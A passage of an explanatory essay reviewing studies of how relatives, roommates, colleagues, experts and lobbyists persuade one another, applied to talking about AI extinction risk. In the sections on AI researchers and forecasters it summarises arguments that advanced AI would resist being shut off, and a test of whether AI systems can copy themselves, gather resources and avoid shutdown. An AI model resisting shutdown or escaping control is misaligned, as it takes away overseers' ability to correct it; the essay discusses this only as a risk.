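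Researchers have two main ways around the problem. They can study people who were randomly assigned to live together, such as university roommates. If researchers record the students' views before they meet, later movement towards a roommate's original views cannot come from choosing a similar friend or from something that happened to both of them in the same building. However, this method only covers relationships that begin between strangers. Researchers can also study existing families by randomly choosing which ones receive a message, giving it to one member and then surveying another, but this only tests the effect of that particular message.

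### Children's lessons and parents' concern

Lawson et al. (2019), in *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents*, used the second approach in a school experiment in coastal North Carolina. They randomly assigned 26 science teachers to teach either a special climate curriculum or their usual lessons. In the climate curriculum, pupils aged 10 to 14 learned how climate affects local wildlife, did a field project and interviewed a parent about changes in the weather. The teachers had no direct contact with the parents. In the autumn and again in early summer, children and parents answered questions that scored their concern about climate change from −8 to +8.

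Children who took the lessons became 2.05 points more concerned than children in the control group (about 13 points on a 0–100 scale). Their parents became 4.29 points more concerned than control parents (about 27 points on the same scale). Concern increased most among fathers and conservatives, who had started least concerned, and daughters influenced their parents more than sons did.

The 27-point effect is about twice what AI systems achieved in the British policy chats. The parents' attitudes also changed twice as much as those of the children who had supposedly persuaded them. Both results are possible, since a parent may take a subject more seriously when her child cares about it, but they are reasons to look closely at the study's design.

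Lawson et al. also report a smaller difference between the two groups of parents, 1.57 points (about 10 on a 0–100 scale), after holding constant the child's own change in concern, how often the family discussed climate change and several other factors. This is not a better estimate of the whole effect, because the lessons were meant to reach parents through the child's change in concern. The remaining difference is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the effect passed entirely through the children's concern, because holding that concern constant should then have left no difference.

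The random assignment was also weaker than it looks. Five teachers withdrew after Hurricane Matthew reduced their teaching time, and only 15 stayed for both years. All the teachers used the new lessons in the second year, so only the first year had a proper control group. The analysis adjusts for the year, but it cannot rule out other differences between the two sets of families. Only 42.9% of households responded, and parents who had enjoyed the interview with their child may have been more willing to complete the second survey.

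The findings about which parents changed most are less certain still. Three terms in the published analysis test whether a child's influence depended on the parent's politics, the parent's sex or the child's sex. Each estimate is less than twice its standard error, so it would not normally count as statistically significant, but the paper marks all three as significant.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that children can make their parents more concerned, but poor evidence of how much. It measured concern, which is closer to a risk belief than to a policy attitude. Also, a parent may listen to a 12-year-old doing her homework because she obviously has no political agenda. A 30-year-old with strong opinions about AI companies doesn't have that advantage. Lawson et al. mention Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina whose son changed his mind about climate change,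 but we can't tell from one case how often sons succeed.

### Climate talk between adults

In early 2015, Goldberg and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,263 US adults how often they discussed global warming with family and friends, and what percentage of climate scientists think humans are causing it. About seven months later, 905 of the respondents answered again.

People who had discussed global warming more in the first survey gave higher estimates of scientific agreement in the second, after the researchers adjusted for their earlier estimates. One standard deviation more discussion predicted an estimate 0.08 standard deviations higher. The reverse relationship was about as strong: one standard deviation more perceived agreement predicted 0.10 standard deviations more discussion. People whose estimates of agreement rose also became more worried about global warming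 and more convinced that it was happening and that humans were causing it.

Goldberg and colleagues suggest that conversation can start a feedback loop, in which talking teaches people about the consensus and knowing about the consensus makes them talk more. By their estimates, the loop is very weak. One extra unit of discussion raises perceived agreement by 0.08 units, which then raises discussion by another 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008 units. The effect of discussion on worry through perceived agreement was 0.018 standard deviations, or less than half a point on a 0–100 scale if the standard deviation is 25.

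Even these small numbers may overstate the influence of conversation, because nobody randomly assigned people to talk. Someone who had just started following climate news might talk more about climate change and also learn more about it from the news. The survey also did not record what people said in these conversations, so arguing with a sceptical brother counted the same as agreeing with a wife.

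The result is even harder to apply to AI. People in the climate study seem to have learned from conversation mainly that scientists agree. Scientists don't agree about extinction risk from AI, so a speaker cannot honestly tell her relatives that they do.

### Roommates, villages and television viewers

Roommate studies avoid the problem of people choosing similar friends. Strother, Piston and colleagues (2020), in *College roommates have a modest but significant influence on each other’s political ideology*, surveyed first-year students at two large American universities in 2009 and 2010. The universities had assigned roommates almost at random. More than 1,600 students answered before the year began and again at its end, and had a roommate who answered at least once.

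College students' politics tended to shift slightly toward their roommate's. But only 24% of students changed how they described their own politics, and those changes were minor, according to TheScienceBreaker's *College roommates influence each other's political ideology*. Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates' political views* reports that more than three-quarters of students whose roommate had different politics described their own the same way seven months later.

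Some students would move towards their roommate's views even without any influence. A very liberal student will nearly always have a more conservative roommate, and most of the students who changed became more moderate. The fair comparison is therefore between students who started with the same views and were given different roommates. However, a label such as "liberal" is a crude measure, because a student could change her mind about several laws and still call herself liberal.

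David Nickerson, a political scientist, found even less influence in his 2005 doctoral dissertation on randomly assigned roommates at a private college. Students' opinions at the start of the year best predicted their opinions at the end. Roommates significantly changed the answers to only two political questions, about President George W. Bush and about gay people, and he asked so many questions that those two results could easily be chance. *Neither influence nor selection*, which tracked political orientation in two studies of social networks, also counts against strong influence.

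Attitudes spread further in an experiment in sixteen Ugandan villages. In *Networks shape political attitude change*, Larson and Lewis (2026) recorded who knew whom, then asked some residents to consider the perspective of refugees living nearby. On average, these residents felt warmer towards refugees immediately afterwards. Two to three weeks later, attitudes had changed substantially across the villages, even among people who had not taken part. The attitudes of people with social ties to each other had become more similar than a general warming would explain.

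Attitudes became warmer among people close to someone who had reacted very positively, and cooler among people close to someone who had reacted very negatively. Influence is a more likely explanation than similarity between friends, because closeness to strong reactors predicted people's attitudes only after they had had time to talk, and not their first reactions. An earlier experiment in four villages, which Larson and Lewis (2024) report in *Reducing Prejudice toward Refugees*, also found that attitudes could spread in either direction.

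If views of AI risk spread in the same way, persuading one family member may also persuade others, and annoying one with a clumsy attempt may put off the rest. A survey of only the person spoken to would miss both effects.

In a 2018 American experiment, James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain tested whether partisan television can influence people who don't watch it. Some participants watched partisan news and others didn't, then they discussed the issue in groups. People who had not watched also changed their opinions after talking to people who had, and the result depended on whether the group included supporters of one party or both. This is good evidence for the two-step flow, because the researchers controlled who saw the programme. But the researchers also chose the groups, so the experiment provides little evidence about families. The non-viewers also heard from several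 people at once, which puts more pressure on them than a single relative can.

### Voting in the same household

Voting is easier to study than opinion because public records show who voted. For *Is Voting Contagious?*, Nickerson (2008) sent canvassers to households with two registered voters. They either encouraged whoever answered the door to vote or, as a placebo, talked about recycling. He then compared turnout among the other registered voters, who had not come to the door. If more of them voted in households where canvassers had encouraged voting, the person who answered must have influenced them, unless they had overheard the conversation.

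From experiments before the September 2002 primaries in Denver and Minneapolis, Nickerson estimated that 60% of the increased tendency to vote passed from the person who answered the door to the other person in the household. Turnout rose by 9.8 percentage points among people who answered the door and by 6.0 points among the people they lived with, according to Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes on political science.

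These figures imply that a housemate can have much more influence than a canvasser. In 100 such households, canvassing produced about ten extra voters among the people who answered the door and about six among their housemates. If those six all lived with the ten, a canvasser's request led one person in ten to vote, while a housemate's decision to vote led six in ten to do so. The difference would be smaller if people who were already going to vote also passed the message on.

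The 9.8-point effect at the door is unusually large. Enos and Fowler (2015) cite a pooled analysis of more than 200 turnout experiments in which door-to-door canvassing raised turnout by 1.0 point on average. That average probably includes people the canvassers never reached, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But if a typical visit has a smaller effect, one housemate also has less to pass on to the other.

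Turnout also spreads without persuasion. A wife who is going to vote can remind her husband and give him a lift, even if his opinions don't change and he votes for the other side.

In a British experiment in 2012, turnout rose most in households whose members were likely to disagree about politics. Foos and de Rooij (2016), in *All in the Family*, randomly assigned one registered voter in each household to one of three groups. Labour Party volunteers telephoned the first group with a fairly neutral message encouraging them to vote and the second with a much more partisan one, while the third received no call. The researchers then checked whether the other members of the household had voted.

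The calls raised turnout among the other members of the household more when the household supported rival parties than when it supported the same one, and this difference was larger with the partisan message. Foos and de Rooij infer from this that people had discussed the call, because copying a housemate would not depend on how partisan the message was. So disagreement does not necessarily stop relatives from talking about politics. But the experiment does not show whether the other members had changed their minds or were voting to cancel out the vote of the person who took the call.

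Roommates have a weaker influence on each other's turnout. In 63% of 225 pairs of randomly assigned roommates at Florida State University, both roommates voted in 2016 or neither did. That was 3 percentage points more than chance would produce among students of the same sex who had chosen the same hall and type of room, which was not a statistically significant difference. The difference was 5 points and just significant in 2018, and was no longer detectable by 2020.

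### Whether relatives persuade better than strangers

Only the evidence on turnout allows a comparison within a single experiment, in which housemates probably did better than canvassers. For opinions, the studies differ too much for a fair comparison. Lawson et al.'s raw figure for parents is far above the 4.7 points that lay people achieved in written chats with strangers, but it measures worry rather than a policy attitude, and it followed months of lessons. Goldberg and colleagues' figure for worry is less than a quarter of the 0.08 standard deviations typical of deep canvassing, but it describes ordinary family conversations, most of which were probably not attempts to persuade.

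It is also unclear whether closeness itself makes people persuasive. Foos and de Rooij (2019) raise this question about voting, where relatives may influence each other only because they see each other every day. Research on student drinking offers limited evidence that closeness matters. *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes* describes a study in which binge drinking spread more between assigned roommates who considered themselves best friends than between those who were not friends. However, the roommates chose whether to become friends, and a shared liking for drinking may have influenced that choice. Opinions may also spread differently from drinking, which friends do together.

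Relatives probably have a large advantage in getting someone to listen and a smaller one in getting her to agree. A mother will usually hear her son out, but she may discount his new enthusiasm because she knows his past ones.

### Advice for talking to relatives about AI risk

People who encourage such conversations usually advise raising the subject more than once, connecting it to something listeners care about, letting them reason for themselves and ending with a specific request. The studies above concern climate change, elections, refugees and general ideology, so they provide only indirect evidence about this advice.

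Evidence is mixed on whether raising the subject repeatedly persuades people more. Roommates change each other's politics only slightly, even after living together for most of a year. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each further talk adds less than the one before. *Heterogeneous peer effects of college roommates on academic performance*, a study of 5,272 undergraduates, suggests that roommates' grades become more alike the longer they live together, but that could be because they study together. Repetition may be more useful for keeping an effect from fading, as the effect of the British chats did within months. A speaker would do better to wait until she has something new to say, since relatives who keep hearing the same case may only learn to avoid the subject.

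A daughter who wants to persuade her father about AI could also talk to other people he knows. In Uganda, attitudes continued to change as people talked among themselves. If her mother is interested too, her father will hear about AI more often than he would from his daughter alone.

Lawson et al.'s curriculum used local wildlife and weather to make climate change personally relevant. Every treated class had these lessons, so the experiment cannot show whether relevance made the difference. Petty and Cacioppo's work on elaboration gives a better reason to expect relevance to help, provided the arguments are strong. For example, a teacher whose daughter tells her that AI will soon replace schools will probably ask detailed questions about how.

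Some evidence supports letting listeners reason for themselves. The North Carolina pupils interviewed their parents instead of lecturing them, and canvassers in Miami asked voters to draw on their own experience. But neither experiment isolated the effect of the questions, and Santoro and colleagues found that attentive listening did not make a story more persuasive. A better argument is that opinions formed this way may last longer. In Chong and Druckman's experiments, people who had thought deliberately and formed their own opinion were more likely to keep it. The listener may still reach the opposite conclusion. On a question that divides experts, the speaker has to accept that, and may learn something from the listener's objections.

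The strongest evidence is for making a specific request, although it concerns what people do rather than what they think. Nickerson's canvassers asked people to do one simple thing on a known date, and the effect spread to people who had never spoken to a canvasser. Vague willingness is much less reliable, because most people who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition never signed it. Someone whose aunt already favours rules on AI could therefore name a particular bill, find her representative's address and offer to help her write the letter that afternoon.

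Such a request suits relatives who already agree, and polls suggest that most do, at least about regulation in general. It could backfire with a sceptical brother, as may have happened in the divided households that Foos and de Rooij studied. He might write to the same representative and ask her to vote against the bill.

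## Colleagues and AI experts

An engineer who trains language models can check an argument about AI risk against what she knows of the systems, which most people's relatives can't do. This could make her easier to persuade with a good argument and harder to persuade with a bad one. She may also have heard the argument before, as the self-described experts at the Harvard talk may have. The evidence on people like her comes from interviews, two long debates and several surveys, and hardly any of it is experimental.

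### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates selected 92 of them through papers submitted to two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021 and the other five through recommendations. Gates asked for their views on the future of AI but also presented arguments for worrying about it, so each interview was partly an attempt at persuasion.

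The first argument in the case was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, because they can't pursue their goals once they are off. The second argument is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will share some intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and surviving.

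The researchers were split on both arguments. Some expected normal AI development to solve the problem, or testing to catch it before a system was released. Others replied that people don't do exactly what anyone intends either, or that nobody would give a system a goal that led it to resist being shut off. About a fifth thought humanity would never build AI with such general abilities, so they had little reason to worry about how it would behave.

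Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five to six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked said they had changed their mind about something.

These figures are high for one conversation with a stranger, but they rest on people's own accounts of what changed their minds, which Graham and Coppock found unreliable. The follow-up question was also a plain yes or no, and it was not about policy. A researcher could truthfully say yes because she had become more worried, decided that the arguments were weaker than she had thought, or learned a new term.

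Gates also tended not to ask people whether they had changed their mind if it seemed very unlikely, especially if they were frustrated. It became an explicit question only in later interviews. If none of the 39 people Gates didn't ask had changed their mind, the share would be 24 out of 97, or 25%, instead of 41%. The true figure is probably between the two.

There was no control group, so the interviewed researchers had to judge how much the interview had affected them, apart from everything else they had read and seen in those months. People who reported changing their mind during the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect later. Gates took this as a sign that the first answer was meaningful. It may also mean that some people are more inclined to give an interviewer encouraging answers and did so both times.

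A few transcripts give more direct evidence. Thirty researchers said at some point that very general AI would never be built, and nine of them also estimated when it might be. The analysts checked four of these nine interviews, and in all four the estimate came later, which is consistent with the person having reconsidered. However, changing a forecast from "never" to "in 200 years" is very different from coming to support a law.

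### What researchers like to read

Gates also looked at which written materials researchers found compelling. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the researchers preferred texts aimed at a machine-learning audience, which tended to be more technical, less philosophical and written by other machine-learning researchers. However, the researchers could have enjoyed a text without agreeing with it.

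In the same paper, Severin Field tested whether such texts change minds by randomly assigning one of four short readings to each of 111 people with experience in machine learning. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale.

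Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but no text had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs. The sample was too small to detect any but a very large effect. 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a simple comparison of two groups of 22 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one point, which is a quarter of the whole scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive, but an effect the size of those in the canvassing experiments would still be too small to detect.

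Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. Almost two-thirds had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The sample also included about ten AI safety researchers, mostly from Field's own fellowship programme, who would produce some correlation on their own because they know the terms and worry about the risks.

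### A tournament of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, held a much longer debate, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Half of the 170 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in short-term forecasting competitions, and half were specialists in particular risks. Each person first made forecasts alone on 59 questions about long-run dangers to humanity, then debated them in a group of superforecasters or a group of specialists, and then debated them again after the organisers merged each group with one of the other kind. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

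The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's report on a later study, that neither group persuaded the other much, although the organisers rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments.

Critics thought the tournament had not tested the arguments fairly. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the case for AI risk before, and that they could not absorb it in a couple of months while also debating a dozen other questions. One participant noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said discussion had dwindled as the tournament went on.

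The superforecasters held firm, but they were wrong about the pace of AI progress. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups badly underestimated it, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to test results that AI systems later achieved. This weakens their claim to foresee AI progress but doesn't settle the argument about extinction, because someone can expect AI to become very capable and still think it unlikely to kill everyone.

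### Eight weeks between sceptics and the worried

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller study that addressed some of the criticisms. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In the tournament, the eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The organisers expected them to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

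The sceptics read introductory material on AI risk and could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for the source of their disagreement. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

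| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean of the sceptics | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Mean of the concerned participants | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians fell by a fifth, but little of this was due to the debate. Almost all of the change came from the concerned side, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species survived the arrival of humans, which bears on the argument itself. Among the sceptics, five people raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

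Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the sceptics and the concerned participants each described the other group's case much as that group did. People can summarise an argument accurately without appreciating its strength, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But spending more time explaining the basic case would probably not have helped.

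### What a crux is, and why the best one closes so little of the gap

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes. In this study, a crux is a question that will be answered fairly soon, usually by 2030, and whose answer would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. A good crux would change those estimates substantially, and both answers must be reasonably likely. For example, an AI system that killed thousands of people would alarm almost any sceptic, but a sceptic who thinks this has almost no chance of happening by 2030 does not expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it does.

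The question whose answer was expected to bring the two sides closest together asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests whether AI systems have dangerous abilities. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

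In a hypothetical example of how such a figure arises, a concerned researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that METR will reach this conclusion, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 1%.

| | Concerned researcher's estimate of the risk | Sceptic's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 35% | 1% | 34 |
| If it does not | 22.5% | 0.09% | 22.4 |

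Each person's estimates have to fit together. Hers do, because 0.20 × 35 + 0.80 × 22.5 = 25. If they averaged to anything else, she should change her present estimate today. To get one expected gap for the pair, take the midpoint of their two probabilities for the finding, which is 10.5%:

expected gap = 0.105 × 34 + 0.895 × 22.4 = 23.6 points.

The gap is expected to fall by 1.3 points, or 5%. But if METR finds the abilities, the gap grows to 34 points, because the finding alarms the worried person far more than the sceptic. A crux can therefore be useful on average even when one of its two answers would widen the gap.

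The gap is expected to narrow only because they disagree about how likely the finding is. If they gave it the same probability, the expected gap would stay at 24.9 points, because neither person's estimate would change on average. Instead, each expects the other's estimate to move more. The sceptic is almost sure that METR will find nothing and that the other person will lower her estimate to 22.5%. She thinks there is a fair chance that he will have to multiply his by ten.

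The 5% figure is for a single question. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, so the combined effect could be larger. The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect any question to change their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1%.

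Some questions that people often argue about had no value as cruxes for the median person on either side, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them. Two colleagues could argue for hours about AI's effect on growth, and settling the question might not change either one's estimate.

### Why neither side moved

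Different background views about how the world changes explain part of the disagreement. The sceptics assumed that change is usually slow, while the concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Their timelines fit this difference. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at most economically important thinking by 2100. But the concerned participants' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

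When the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, such as a collapse in population or well-being, the two sides' median estimates were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI could do such damage and whether anyone would survive. People with the same values could disagree about both. *Why They Disagree*, which analyses arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, notes that such divisions persist even though both sides want AI to benefit humanity and avoid catastrophe. It sorts each side's premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral claims. Two colleagues could do the same before arguing, to find out which kind of premise they dispute.

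The two sides also had different standards of evidence. If most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed by 2030 on a theoretical solution, the median concerned participant would lower her estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change his. The sceptics put little weight on long chains of reasoning, but their median estimate would rise tenfold if METR found the dangerous abilities. This suggests showing a sceptical engineer an experiment on a real system before giving her an essay about future ones. But these figures are people's predictions of their own reactions, and she might well find reasons to dismiss the experiment when she sees it.

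People's worldviews are hard to separate from their standards of evidence, because anyone who thinks the world rarely changes suddenly will reasonably demand more evidence that a sudden change is coming. To separate the two, researchers could give the same people a many-step argument for a slow change and a simple demonstration of a fast one, and see which they resist.

The choice of participants probably made agreement less likely. The organisers looked for people on opposite sides who could defend their positions well, and such people have usually dealt with the obvious objections already. An undecided colleague might change their views much more. The study also had only 22 participants, so it is weak evidence of how AI researchers in general respond to debate.

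A sceptic could also argue that 80 hours of exposure to the case for AI risk did not move her colleagues because the case was weak. But the concerned participants heard the sceptics' case too, and most of those who lowered their estimates gave other reasons for doing so. If failure to persuade shows that an argument is bad, both sides had bad arguments. The result fits at least as well with both groups giving too much weight to their initial views.

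The most informative question for each side was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics would become more worried if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk reached 5%. The concerned participants would become much less worried if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, but this wouldn't change the median sceptic's view at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think people treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence, though they can't rule out normative influence (the wish to fit in). Either way, a computer-vision researcher is more likely to take notice if a colleague in the field becomes worried than if someone who has worked on AI safety for a decade is still worried.

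Colleagues may be able to agree on what to do without agreeing on how likely the harm is. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The study did not measure policy attitudes, so nobody knows how many others would have agreed. Still, a speaker could ask a sceptical colleague about a specific rule before trying to raise her estimate of the risk.

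### What AI researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers show how much room there is to persuade them, but the results depend heavily on the question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports 4,260 usable responses, collected in June and July 2024, from researchers who had published AI papers. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of respondents gave an answer about existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

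An earlier survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives a very different impression. In 2023 the group asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities, and about 40% of those who answered gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this approach treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. That is a fair criticism of the probabilities as forecasts, but their own question let people name only their greatest worry, so it could miss other serious ones.

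The two results are compatible because the 40% figure measures belief in the risk, while the 3% figure measures how important respondents consider it. A researcher who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of disaster in a few decades, and who sees criminals using AI for fraud today, might well name fraud. She would then count towards the 40% but not the 3%. Another 4% of the answers in the 2024 survey were about alignment and control, and 1% were about people losing power over their lives, so the share with a related worry may have been as high as 8%.

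Most researchers are also hopeful. In the 2024 survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate poll. In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Someone who tries to persuade a colleague with this view that AI is dangerous may find that the colleague already agrees but still wants to build it.

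Experts' general attitudes to responsibility and regulation are less divided. Two-thirds of the researchers in the 2024 survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. The 1,013 AI experts in a Pew survey wanted more regulation, as the public did, but were more optimistic than the public about the technology. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some must have agreed with both statements. None of these questions was about binding rules on the most powerful systems. Response rates were also low in O'Donovan's survey (about 8%) and Field's (about 10%).

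Reports of expert opinion can misstate what the experts were asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's report first said that its expert panel on AI gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% probability. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel had actually predicted that 23% of its own members would choose that scenario as the closest match to events. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected. A speaker who quotes such a number to a colleague in the field should first check what question the experts answered, because the colleague may know it.

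### A letter from inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Putting their names to it was harder than ticking a box in an anonymous survey, but the signatures can't show whether colleagues, or anyone else, persuaded them.

Suppose the firms employed 20,000 people in total and one in ten already agreed with the letter. Its organisers could collect 1,100 signatures from those 2,000 people without changing anyone's mind, just by telling them about the letter and making them feel safe signing it. The list would be identical if half the signatories had been sceptics until a colleague talked to them over lunch.

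Signatures that cluster within teams would not show that colleagues persuaded one another, because people who worry about AI often choose to work on safety together. Someone who has agreed for years may also wait to sign until enough others have, as in Granovetter's threshold model, and she then looks the same as someone whose colleagues changed her mind. Some people may sign because it would be awkward to refuse when the colleagues around them have signed.

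It would help to know how many people declined, because 1,100 signatures from 1,500 requests is a much higher rate than 1,100 from 15,000. A private survey before the letter circulated would help more, because it would show who already agreed. Organisers could then randomly choose which teams get a personal request from a colleague and which get only an email. Comparing signatures between the two groups would show how well colleagues mobilise one another, and a second private survey would show whether they had changed anyone's view.

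The letter could also persuade people who had no part in it. An engineer who thought she was the only worried person in her building now has evidence that she isn't, and Asch's experiments suggest that even one ally makes it much easier to disagree with a group. Her sceptical colleague has less reason to reconsider, because if he assumes that the signatories have always been worried, he learns nothing new from their names. But if one respected engineer who used to dismiss the subject signed, he might ask her what changed her mind.

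## What moves lawmakers

The fourth premise of the argument for talking to people is that persuasion reaches those with power over policy, and only lawmakers can pass binding rules on AI companies. Political scientists have tested this premise by randomly choosing which legislators get a briefing from an advocate, a restaurant meeting with a lobbyist or a phone call from a constituent, then checking what the legislators did. These experiments covered subjects such as veterans, school bullying and smoking. There is much less evidence on AI, though it includes briefings by the campaign group ControlAI and an experiment with emails to legislators.

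Most of these experiments measure public acts of support, namely votes, social media posts or cosponsorship (adding one's name to a colleague's bill).

### Advocates and lobbyists

Camp and colleagues ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The first covered 81 of the 99 members of a southern state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. All the bills had costs. One encouraged employers to give veterans paid time off on Veterans Day, and business groups opposed it.

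The researchers randomly assigned 24 members to a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature, and another 29 to a staffer from the legislature's Veterans' Caucus. Each of these members was due to hear about four randomly chosen bills, and the advocate and the staffer gave the same information.

Members cosponsored 16.3% of the bills that nobody had briefed them on, 13.5% of those the advocate covered and 26.7% of those the staffer covered. The gap of more than 10 percentage points between the staffer's bills and the unbriefed ones probably overstates his effect, because his briefings happened to cover two bills that members liked anyway unusually often.

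A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 60% of members cosponsor a popular bill and 10% cosponsor an ordinary one, whatever anyone tells them. If popular bills make up 30% of the staffer's briefings but only 12% of the comparison group, the shares are

staffer's bills: 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 10% = 25%

comparison bills: 0.12 × 60% + 0.88 × 10% = 16%.

The staffer appears to have added 9 points even though his briefings had no effect.

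Camp and colleagues corrected for this by comparing briefed and unbriefed members on the same bill. The staffer's estimated effect fell to 4.0 points (standard error 3.1), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 2-point decrease to a 10-point increase. The advocate's estimated effect was −1.2 points (standard error 2.1).

Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators find nonpartisan staff more credible than outside advocates, which is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Members cosponsored in 31 of 116 member-bill pairs (26.7%) with the staffer as the messenger, and in 13 of 96 (13.5%) with the advocate. After adjustment, the difference between the two messengers is 5.2 points, with a standard error of about 3.7 points if the two estimates are independent, so it could easily be chance.

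The other three experiments were done by email, with tweets as the measure of support, in a northern state whose legislators are well paid and sit all year. In 2016 and 2017 a private college's lobbyist asked about 200 legislators to tweet their support for two items in the state budget. He also sent each of them a one-page research report on one of the two items, chosen at random. In the first year legislators tweeted support for 1.4% of the items they had received a report on and 2.9% of the others, and in the second year the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%. Legislators who received a report on the same item in both years were no more supportive of it than those who never received one.

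Because the lobbyist asked everyone to tweet, these two experiments tested only whether the report added anything to the request. In 2018, the president of a trade association tested the request itself by emailing 96 legislators about student aid and not emailing 100 others. Nobody in either group tweeted.

The three experiments together produced only about 21 tweets, so they could have detected a large effect but not a small one. Counting tweets can also miss support that legislators express elsewhere. One legislator wrote back to the lobbyist that he was "on board" and was talking to the chair of the higher education committee.

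In a California experiment, lobbying worked only when it took place over a meal. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) reports that a lobbying firm randomly divided the state's legislators into three groups. The firm invited one group to a restaurant, asked another for a meeting at the office and did not contact the third. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staffer for a social media post supporting a policy.

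*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' own article for Good Authority, reports that legislators in the restaurant group gave public support over 25 percentage points more often than those in either other group. Camp and colleagues put the effect at 12 points. Neither account explains the difference, but the larger figure may cover only legislators who accepted the invitation, while the smaller one may cover everyone invited. California has 120 legislators, so each group had about 40 people, and a 25-point difference is about ten legislators.

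Grose and colleagues suggest that people at a restaurant are in a better mood and face fewer interruptions. A guest may also feel indebted to her host. None of these explanations requires her to learn anything about the policy. The meals were least effective with legislators whose politics were far from the lobbyist's, so the meals may mostly have led sympathetic legislators to say publicly what they already thought.

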